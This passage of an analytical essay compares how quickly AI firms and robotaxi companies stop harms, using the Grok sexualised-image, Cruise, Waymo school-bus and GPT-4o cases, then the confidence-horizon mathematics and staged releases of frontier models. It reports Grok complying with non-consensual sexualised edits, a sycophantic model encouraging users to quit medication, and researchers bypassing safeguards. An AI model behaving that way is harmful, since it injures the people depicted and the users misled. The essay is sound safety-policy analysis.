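After the new rules, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so a working safeguard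 was possible. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found explicit AI-made content on Grok.

The delay is hard to explain by technical difficulty. The number of images fell as soon as X limited who could make them, and in March 2025 OpenAI had limited its image generator within days because it was short of chips. A company can also have commercial reasons to wait. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*), so few people may have had the job of pressing for a stop.

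#### How regulators responded

The governments that acted fastest blocked Grok altogether. Indonesia did so on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. The Philippines followed, then lifted its ban on 21 January after xAI agreed to change the tool there.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain itself. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission announced another on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). California's attorney general had also begun one. In the United States, though, the tool kept running with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

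These investigations have moved far more slowly than the images spread. By 14 October 2026, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and was still collecting evidence. The European Commission had not announced an outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that the case would test whether the EU could enforce its rules at all.

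The European Commission is also examining whether X should have assessed the risks of Grok's functions and submitted a report before adding them. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. If the Commission decides that the law required an assessment, that decision could make companies look for this kind of misuse before future releases, but it can't shorten the response lag in this case.

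### Cruise in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise representatives met California's DMV the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video its staff saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

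Cruise's leadership had already discussed the dragging by the morning of 3 October, according to the published findings of an investigation that the law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out for the company. More than 100 employees knew about it before that day's meetings with officials. The law firm concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging by playing the full video. But nobody from Cruise told the DMV about it in words, and the regulator went up to ten days without knowing the most important fact about the crash.

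On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service, with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days later, it also stopped driverless operation in the rest of the country, a step that TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* describes as voluntary.

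The response lag depends on whether it is measured from when the DMV or Cruise knew what had happened. It was 11 days for the DMV, counting from when it received the full video, and three weeks for Cruise. Cruise could have reduced its lag to hours by grounding its cars on the morning of 3 October.

Cruise later estimated that, without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If each of the 950 vehicles with the affected software drove 100 miles a day, they would have covered about two million miles in those three weeks, with a 2% to 20% chance of a second such crash. The same delay would be much more dangerous with a larger fleet. At the 360,000 miles a day that Waymo now drives in California, the same fault would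 cause such a crash between once every four weeks and once every nine months.

The recall came after the cars had stopped. A software recall is an official notice of a defect together with a remedy, which the company can usually send to the cars over the internet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) is dated 2 November, while NHTSA (2023) dates the company's report 7 November. The new software was meant to keep a car still after a crash like this one. Cruise installed it in its supervised test cars but never resumed its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

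Before the crash, San Francisco had asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to set safety requirements and let robotaxis expand in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023). Smaller steps would have reduced the number of cars with the fault, but would not have removed the fault itself, which was rare enough to get through most trials.

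### Waymo and school buses

American states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

Austin, Texas, had the same problem as Atlanta. Cameras on Austin's school buses record passing cars, and the school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars between the start of the school year in August and late November. Five happened in November, after Waymo told the district that it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the times when buses pick up and drop off children, but Waymo refused.

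Waymo said it had finished installing a fix across its fleet by 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which mostly formalized a change the cars already had. But the cars kept passing buses. By late January 2026, Austin had recorded more than 20 violations, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, had opened its own inquiry. Federal regulators were still investigating in November 2026, more than a year after the video from Atlanta.

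Preparing a fix, the middle part of the response lag, mattered most in this case. Waymo could update every car quickly, but it first had to write software that recognised a stopped bus from any angle and in any traffic. A rollback would have helped only if an earlier version had handled buses correctly. Waymo's cars pass buses illegally so rarely that a few weeks without a violation were weak evidence that the fix had worked.

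Waymo had a reasonable argument for keeping its cars on the road. Nobody had reported an injury from these incidents when it announced the recall, and Waymo estimates that its cars are in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would be. By that estimate, its California fleet has about eight injury-causing crashes a month at current mileage. Human drivers covering only the miles with passengers on board would have about 22. Grounding the whole fleet could therefore injure more people than it protected, although some passengers would take a bus or walk instead.

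That argument is much weaker against the school district's request. If Waymo had kept its cars off the road in that one city for a few hours on school days, it would have lost some rides but removed nearly all of the risk from the fault until it had a working fix.

### Who can order a stop

The California DMV could stop Cruise's driverless cars by suspending the company's permission to run them. Requesting a hearing would not have lifted the suspension, and police could impound any car Cruise ran in violation of the order. Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before its driverless cars could return to service.

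X needed no permit to release Grok's image editor. Ofcom therefore has to show that the company broke the law, and the feature can stay on during the investigation. Ofcom must gather evidence, send X a provisional decision and consider its reply before making a final decision. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site, but Ofcom (2026) said in February that the law sets a high bar for this, partly because of its effect on freedom of expression.

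Ofcom has even less power over other AI products. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, it has no authority over a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. Ofcom also said it could investigate X for spreading illegal images but could not investigate the standalone Grok service, the version of Grok with the weakest safeguards, for creating them.

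A permit doesn't guarantee a quick response. The DMV took 11 days to suspend Cruise after it had the full video, longer than X took to restrict Grok after the first warnings. Waymo has kept its permits throughout the school-bus investigations. Regulators without permit powers can still get companies to fix problems by asking. Ofcom noticed that some accounts without a proper age check could see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it.

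Governments can also cut off an AI product within days, as Indonesia and Malaysia did when they blocked all of Grok, including the uses that nobody had complained about. Most governments would probably hesitate to block ChatGPT, because it has more than a billion weekly users, some of whom rely on it for work or for help in a crisis. A power to suspend one feature would be easier to use. It would have been enough in the Grok case, where almost all the harm came from editing pictures of real people.

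The European Union has since chosen a different remedy, a ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will help much if regulators don't vigorously enforce the ones they have. A specific ban should at least make a violation easier to prove, but it will speed up the response only if authorities act on it within days.

### What a rollback leaves behind

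When a regulator grounds a robotaxi fleet, the cars stop causing new injuries at once. Restoring an earlier version of a chatbot also stops the faulty model from giving new answers, but some of the answers it already gave continue to do harm. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o without knowing who had taken its advice, and someone it encouraged in April 2025 to leave a job or stop taking a medicine may have done so after the rollback was complete.

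Images are worse, because each new person who sees or copies a fake picture adds to the harm, even if Grok never makes another. Victims told Nolan that X had not answered their reports and that the pictures were still online. Besides turning the feature off, X would have to decide to find and delete the images that Grok's account had posted, and it could not delete the copies that people had saved. A company that takes a week to act on this kind of harm can't make up for the delay by acting thoroughly afterwards.

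The dates and amounts of exposure in the four cases are as follows. The message and mileage totals are rough estimates based on the assumptions above.

| Case | First harm | First warning | Decision to act | Effective stop | Exposure before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Before release, from expert testers | 27 April | 29 April | Up to about 7 billion messages |
| Grok image editing | Late December 2025 | By 2 January 2026 | 8 or 9 January for non-paying users; 14 January for everyone | About 14 January on X; none on the app and website by the end of January | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images on X by 8 January |
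| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | 3 October for Cruise's leaders; by 13 October for the DMV | 24 October, by the DMV | 24 October in California; 26 October elsewhere | About 2 million miles |
| Waymo and school buses | By September 2025 | September 2025 | Software fix installed by 17 November; recall in December | None by late January 2026; investigations still open in November | More than 20 illegal passes in Austin by late January 2026 |

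## How much further growth past safe use can justify

A year without a serious accident gives a company some reason to expect another, but less reason if it will have ten times as many users. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London worked out how much further use a record of safe operation can justify. The paper refines their *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021). Both papers use self-driving vehicles as the example, but the method can apply to the early release of any product.

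Bishop and colleagues wanted an alternative to proving safety outright, which takes too long. By a calculation they cite, a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. Waymo's fleet had driven about that far without a human driver by mid-2026, more than five years after it opened to the public. The researchers therefore ask how likely a product is to get through a limited amount of further use without a mishap, meaning whatever harmful event the company wants to predict, such as a death or any crash.

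### The confidence horizon

The calculation starts with a pre-release estimate of the probability that the product has no fault that would ever cause a mishap. For a vehicle, this prior probability could be based on simulations, track tests and design checks. In the researchers' main example, it is 90%.

The company then releases the product on a small scale, and no mishap occurs. That makes a dangerous fault less likely, because a faulty product might have caused a mishap by now. The size of the reduction depends on how often the fault would cause mishaps. Nobody knows that frequency, so Bishop and colleagues assume the worst case.

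The worst fault is neither very common nor very rare. If a fault caused a crash on every ride, the first ride would have revealed it. If it caused one crash in a trillion rides, it would hardly matter. The most worrying fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to strike soon. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst case always combines some probability of no fault with a fault that strikes at one particular rate. In that case:

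chance of no mishap in further use = (P + (1 − P) × s^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × s)

Here P is the prior probability that the product has no dangerous fault, k is the amount of further use as a multiple of past use, and s is the chance that a faulty product would have got through its past use without a mishap. The worst case is the value of s that makes the result smallest.

With a prior of 90% and five times as much further use, the worst value of s is about 69%. The clean record then lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 7%. If the fault exists, it has about an 84% chance of causing a mishap during the further use. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of a mishap, which leaves 94% confidence that none will happen.

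The confidence horizon is the amount of future use for which the record supports the chosen level of confidence. It equals k times past use. Bishop and colleagues use k = 5 in most of their examples and treat it as giving about 95% confidence with a prior of 90%. Their table of exact results shows how strongly k depends on the prior:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further use with 95% confidence, as a multiple of past use |
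|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 93% | 10 |
| 95% | 100 |

A company that thinks its product has a 50% chance of having a dangerous fault can justify only a fifth more use than it already has. At the other end of the table, a small change in the prior makes a large difference. A prior of 90% allows three times as much further use, while 95% allows a hundred times as much, and few experts could say which is right for a new product.

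The prior also limits the total risk. If a 90% prior is correct, the chance that the product will ever cause a mishap is at most 10%, however long people use it. A company that keeps extending its horizon therefore doesn't add another 5% risk each time.

### From amount of use to months

How many months a horizon measured in rides or messages lasts depends on the rate of use. If a fleet stays the same size and every car drives as much as before, the horizon is k times the time elapsed so far. With k = 5, two months without a mishap would justify ten more, enough to complete a one-year trial.

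A growing fleet uses up its horizon sooner. If a company adds the same number of cars every month, total use grows with the square of time, so after twice as long the fleet has driven four times as far. The horizon ends when total use reaches k + 1 times its current level:

horizon = (√(k + 1) − 1) × elapsed time

For k = 5, the horizon is about 1.45 times the elapsed time, so after one year it is about 17 months. The number of cars the company adds each month doesn't change this, as long as it stays constant.

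When production suddenly rises, the horizon shrinks. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a factory has made cars at a steady rate for five years, which gives a horizon of 7.2 years. If production then quadruples, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes about three years to recover.

The drop can be much larger when a small trial turns into mass production. Bishop and colleagues describe a trial with five vehicles over 24 months. If the fleet stayed at five, its clean record would justify ten more years of driving. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, that period falls to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months. Smaller steps therefore give the company more time to learn before it goes beyond what its record supports.

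Bishop and colleagues give no formula for use that keeps doubling, but their reasoning leads to one. Once use has been doubling at a steady rate for a while, total use to date doubles at the same rate. The horizon again ends when total use reaches k + 1 times its current level, which takes log₂(k + 1) doublings:

horizon = log₂(k + 1) × doubling time

For k = 5, that is about 2.6 doublings. At ChatGPT's launch rate of one doubling every 8.6 days, the horizon would have been about 22 days, assuming that use grew as fast as the number of users. At Waymo's average rate between 2024 and 2026, when rides doubled about every seven months, it would have been about 18 months.

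Each safe month lengthens the horizon if the fleet is fixed or grows by equal additions, but under steady doubling the horizon never gets longer, however many safe months have passed. Stronger prior confidence (a higher k) doesn't help much under doubling. At ChatGPT's launch rate, even k = 100 would give a horizon of only 57 days, whereas a fixed fleet with the same k would have a horizon of a century after one safe year.

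A fleet can grow rapidly even with a short horizon, because each further day without a mishap extends the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a test fleet triples every month, from one car to three and then nine. With a prior of 80%, a target of 90% confidence and therefore k = 3, each increase stays within the horizon. By the end of the third month the fleet has completed 13 car-months of driving, which justifies another 39, or a little over four months for nine cars. But each month, someone has to confirm that nothing went wrong before the fleet triples again.

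A step increase in use can shorten the horizon much more abruptly. Suppose a feature has had steady use for 12 months, which gives a horizon of 60 months at k = 5. If the company then makes it available to fifty times as many people, each month brings as much use as 50 months did before, and the horizon shrinks to about five weeks. If those five weeks pass without a mishap, the horizon lengthens to about seven months, because the record of safe use is now much larger.

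| How use grows | Horizon in calendar time | Example with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | k × elapsed time | 60 months, after 12 months |
| Equal additions each month | (√(k + 1) − 1) × elapsed time | About 17 months, after 12 months |
| Keeps doubling | log₂(k + 1) × doubling time | 22 days at ChatGPT's launch rate; 18 months at Waymo's 2024 to 2026 rate |
| Constant, then a fifty-fold jump | k × elapsed time ÷ 50 | About five weeks, after 12 months |

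### Exposure during a delay

Doubling also determines how much of a product's total exposure falls within a delay, such as the time a company takes to stop a known harm. If use doubles every D days and the delay lasts L days, total use at the start of the delay was 2^(−L/D) of the total at the end. The rest took place during the delay:

share of exposure within the delay = 1 − 2^(−L/D)

If use of a product doubles every 8.6 days and the company takes 11 days to decide what to do, about 59% of all use up to that point would have happened during the delay. If use doubles every seven months, the share is only about 7%, even with a 22-day delay. The delays are about as long as those in the Grok and Cruise cases, but the growth rates come from ChatGPT and Waymo, so the percentages are illustrations, not measurements of either case.

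The growth rate has the larger effect in this comparison. If the 22-day delay had occurred at ChatGPT's launch rate, 83% of all exposure would have occurred during the delay. The formula does not fit a feature that everyone receives at once and uses steadily from the first day, where the share is the delay divided by the time since release. If a company noticed a fault two days after release and removed the feature four days after release, half of the exposure would have come after it knew.

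A detection lag also shortens the confidence horizon. If harms take six weeks to come to light, the company can vouch only for use that is at least six weeks old, and its horizon starts from that point. For steady doubling:

remaining horizon = log₂(k + 1) × doubling time − detection lag

At Waymo's 2024 to 2026 rate, a six-week lag would reduce the horizon from about 18 months to a little under 17. At ChatGPT's launch rate, the 22-day horizon would end 20 days before the lag did. At ChatGPT's recent doubling time of about 20 months, the same lag would leave a horizon of about four years, but OpenAI replaces its models much more often than every four years.

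### Software updates

Bishop and colleagues assume that the probability of a mishap per use stays the same, so neither the product nor the way people use it can change. They think this may hold for a vehicle in a mine or factory, where engineers avoid changing anything critical to safety. For cars on public roads, they say the model would apply only over short periods between updates.

Strictly applied, this rule gives a new version a horizon of zero on its first day, because there is no past use to multiply by five. A company can count the old version's record only if it has good reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was an improvement but had to withdraw it within days, so a company needs separate evidence for that belief.

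In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider when a self-driving car's old safety record might still count after its software changes. The car usually has a simple backup system that can stop it if the main software fails. If this backup prevents most accidents and does not change, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while engineers improve the main software. But after a major change, such as thorough retraining or a move to another country, Zhao and colleagues treat the old and new accident rates as two separate unknowns.

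Researchers have since tried to calculate how much evidence the old record provides after a system or its surroundings change. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) extends the reasoning about fault-free systems to systems that have changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) deals with a car whose software stays the same while its surroundings change.

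In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor wants to know whether the car will fail in fewer than one in 1,000 summer driving situations. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the worst-case confidence that it will meet this target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises that confidence to 89.9%, as much as about 120 more failure-free summer situations would.

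The winter record was therefore worth about an eighth as much as direct evidence, even though the assessor expected summer to be easier. Its value levels off as the record grows, so another million winter situations could not make up for doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and the one-eighth ratio depends on the numbers in their example. But the example suggests that a company should not transfer an old model's whole record to a new one, even when the new one looks better.

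### Changing conditions and clustered failures

As a service expands, the conditions it operates in change. A robotaxi company that opens in Denver after years in Phoenix will meet more snow, and a chatbot that becomes popular with teenagers will get different questions. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a record of summer driving to predict winter driving.

Popov (2025), a colleague at the same university, develops this criticism in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*. He objects to methods that assign one accident probability to every mile, because a mile on an empty motorway is safer than a mile in heavy rain. He prefers to estimate the risk in each kind of condition and how often the car will encounter that condition.

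Under Popov's approach, predicted risk can rise even after driving without accidents. In an example from his talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The riskiest of five kinds of conditions was expected to account for 10% of the miles but accounts for 25%. The clean record lowers the estimated risk in every kind of condition, but the predicted risk for an average mile still rises by about 7% because more of the driving now takes place in the most dangerous conditions. Popov invented the numbers, and without accidents the difference between his method and the usual worst-case method was small. But the usual method was the more optimistic of the two, although it is meant to err on the side of caution.

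Bishop and colleagues also assume that mishaps are independent, so that one ride's outcome does not affect another's. They consider this acceptable when mishaps are rare. However, a power cut could confuse hundreds of robotaxis at once, and all of them might need remote help. Chatbot mishaps can also be linked, because users copy one another's requests. A low count in November would not have predicted how many sexualised images Grok made once people on X started sharing them.

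In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) tested how much the independence assumption matters. They studied software that decides whether a car's safety system should intervene, and asked how confident an assessor could be that the software makes at most one error in 100 decisions. When the assessor had some doubt about independence, a failure-free record at first raised the worst-case confidence, but as the record grew longer, that confidence fell and eventually approached zero.

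This happens because a very long run without failures may mean that conditions have been unusually easy. If failures come in clusters, even unreliable software can go a long time without one. The result concerns the worst case an assessor cannot rule out, so it doesn't mean real software becomes more dangerous as its record improves. The more confident the assessor was that failures were independent, the longer the record continued to help.

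### Koopman's objection to phased release

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, rejects gradually expanding use as a way to establish safety. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that using early mishap-free driving to justify more driving exposes other road users to undue risk. He made the same criticism of phased software updates and of arguments that a system is "probably perfect", a claim close to Bishop and colleagues' prior. He would build up the company's safety case instead.

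Bishop and colleagues agree with part of this, writing that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". Their table shows that someone who wants 95% confidence about a hundred times as much use must already have been about 95% confident at the start. Phased release therefore cannot justify such growth for a company that has little reason to trust its product.

The prior can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues give two examples from spaceflight, where engineers checked expensive software carefully. Early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. An engineer who had put the chance of such a fault at 10% would have been far too optimistic about the Ariane 5 system, and no formula could have corrected that estimate before the first launch.

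Koopman's later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a reason to expect that priors for robotaxis will be wrong. He argues that roads present a huge number of rare situations, many of them unusual combinations of ordinary things. A car may recognise a stop sign and a pedestrian but misunderstand a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Together, these situations cause too many failures to ignore. If Koopman is right, the probability that a robotaxi has no dangerous fault is close to zero, so a prior of 90% is far too high.

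Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the top prize are about one in 292 million, so the sample would probably contain no winner, and someone might wrongly conclude that the prize didn't exist. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. Koopman accepts that fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough in the early stages, but more cars in more cities encounter more rare situations. He argues that a dangerous event reveals a safety problem even if it happens to hurt nobody, because that luck won't last as the fleet grows.

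Koopman's argument is convincing against a company that uses its clean record to show that its cars are safe, but weaker against phased release as a way to limit harm. If the cars have a hidden fault, a fleet of 50 will injure fewer people than a fleet of 5,000 before anyone finds it, whether or not the company's prior was right. The remaining disagreement is about how much risk other road users should bear while the company learns. With a prior of 90% and k = 5, Bishop and colleagues' method allows about a one-in-17 chance of a mishap, which may be acceptable if the mishap is a damaged bumper but is hard to defend if it is a death.

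### After the first mishap

A single mishap ends the confidence horizon. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when even one serious crash would be a strong sign that something is wrong. But it becomes unreasonable for a large fleet, because even a very safe car will eventually crash. A car that causes a fatal crash once every 100 million miles has about a 10% chance of causing one in its first 10 million miles and a 50% chance within 70 million.

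For Waymo, the model is now useful only for rare kinds of accident that have not yet happened. Waymo has already had many crashes with injuries, so ordinary accident statistics can estimate how often those occur. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge a gap between where the model applies and where ordinary statistics do, when a fleet has had a few mishaps but not enough for reliable statistics. Popov calls the broader family of worst-case methods "brittle" for this reason. In his example, two accidents in 500 miles made the methods' predictions too pessimistic to be useful.

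After fixing a fault, a company can start a new record, or it can keep the old one, count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. Littlewood and Wright found the second option more cautious, an older result that *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) highlights. Suppose a company considers every failure rate equally likely at first and wants 90% confidence that the next 100 uses will be free of failures. It needs about 900 successful uses if there have been no failures, or about 1,850 if there has been one. If the failure came after 100 successes, the company would therefore need about 900 more successes with a new record, or about 1,750 more with the old one.

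Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company installed a fix, which supports the cautious method. Koopman suspects that retraining is especially unreliable when a single learned system does everything from interpreting camera images to steering, because engineers may struggle to find the data that will change an unwanted behavior.

### What a mishap means for a chatbot

ChatGPT gives wrong answers every day. If each one counted as a mishap, the prior probability that ChatGPT is free of dangerous faults would be zero, and it would have no confidence horizon. The model makes sense for a chatbot only if a mishap is a new and severe kind of failure, such as the first time the chatbot gives someone workable help with a biological weapon.

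Common failures need a different method. A company whose chatbot handles billions of messages a week can compare how often the chatbot gives a particular kind of bad answer before and after an update. This would miss kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for, which a horizon based on new kinds of failure is meant to address.

A narrow definition may also lead the company to wait for a disaster before it considers its record broken. Bishop and colleagues would prefer to count events that could have caused an accident, although in practice the data may include only serious accidents. For a chatbot, such an event would be an answer with dangerous instructions, even if nobody followed them. If one in 100 of these answers led to harm, counting them all would usually warn the company much earlier, provided it could find them in its logs.

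Even with a narrow definition, a prior of 90% would be hard to justify for a chatbot. Bishop and colleagues do not expect a complex system based on machine learning to be entirely free of dangerous faults. They suggest instead a high prior probability that mishaps are extremely rare. This works almost as well as long as the expected number of mishaps stays far below one. In their example, a test fleet has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and drives one million kilometres, so the chance of an accident is at most 1%.

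ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. To keep the risk of a severe mishap to 1% over one week of that traffic, the mishap rate would have to be below one in 1.8 trillion messages, and no test before release could show that directly. In a trial limited to a million messages, a rate of one in 100 million would keep the risk to the same 1%.

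## Whether fast adoption defeats staged release

Waymo took about three months to go from driverless employee rides in San Diego to a service that anyone there could use. ChatGPT's image generator had 130 million users about a week after its release. The contrast suggests an argument against relying on staged release for AI:

1. AI products reach mass use within days or weeks.
2. Noticing and stopping the harms they cause often takes longer.
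3. Stages protect the public only if a company can notice and stop a harm between one stage and the next.

If all three are true, staging as robotaxi companies practise it cannot protect the public from AI products.

The first premise describes what happens after a company opens access to everyone, but the stages of a staged release come before that. The argument therefore also has to assume that AI companies can't keep access limited for long enough to learn anything.

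### How AI companies have limited access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. The stages limited how good a text generator the public had, but not how many people could use it. Anyone could download each version once it was released, and OpenAI could not take it back. By the final release, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. These partners maintain software that many others depend on, and Anthropic wanted them to fix the flaws in it before attackers had similar models. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found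 in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations. A week later it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. The company was still restricting the latest version in November, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the limit on the most dangerous abilities had lasted seven months.

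*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the limited release to OpenAI's early handling of GPT-2, when the company promoted the model's abilities but withheld it as too dangerous. Society has since adjusted to much stronger text generators. The article acknowledged that Anthropic's caution might be justified, and later results suggest that it was. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated or nearly so.

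The staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was much shorter. In June 2026, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model's release for security reasons. The US government had never made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners and that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

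The preview ran from 26 June until general release on 9 July. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Thirteen days with 20 organisations may be enough to find a safeguard that repeatedly blocks legitimate work, but it is too short to reveal a harm that takes six weeks to appear.

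A company can also release a model to its own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, so the company paused access until it had strengthened the safeguards.

AI companies can therefore hold back a product that people want. But the staged releases of Mythos and GPT-5.6 both ended in one large step, whereas Waymo adds cars and cities one after another. Three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That probably means people who could have used it, since Similarweb estimated that the Claude app had 157 million monthly users even in August. Anthropic had still gone from a few hundred organisations to a mass market in a day. It could have admitted 1% of accounts, then 10%, without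 building anything.

### Quick fixes and slow harms

The second premise is about delay, and some AI faults involve very little. Companies find many of them before release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to run automated attacks on its own safeguards. After release, a large service quickly produces evidence of faults, and a company can withdraw a model within hours.

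Fable 5 is the clearest example of an AI product being stopped quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

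Repairing and reviewing the safeguards took longer than switching the model off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. However, the researchers had been looking for a known kind of weakness, and no victim had to recognise a harm first.

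The second premise is much stronger for harms that develop slowly or that nobody is looking for. Nearly three years after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. A release stage lasting a few weeks would not have revealed how many people became dependent on the chatbot over several months.

In other cases, companies lost time after being warned. OpenAI's expert testers disliked the GPT-4o update before its release, and xAI had clear warnings about Grok almost a week before it restricted image generation. A longer release stage would have helped only if the companies had acted on what they learned.

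Stopping some harms also depends on repairs that an AI company can't make. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes were likely to follow. But serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Users then had to install the fixes. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April and withdrawn it a week later, attackers could have kept using any flaws they had found that week.

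### Time for society to adapt

The third premise is too strict. Even if a company notices nothing during a stage, limiting access means a hidden fault harms fewer people during that time. A stage can also give people outside the company time to prepare, as the Mythos stage did for software companies.

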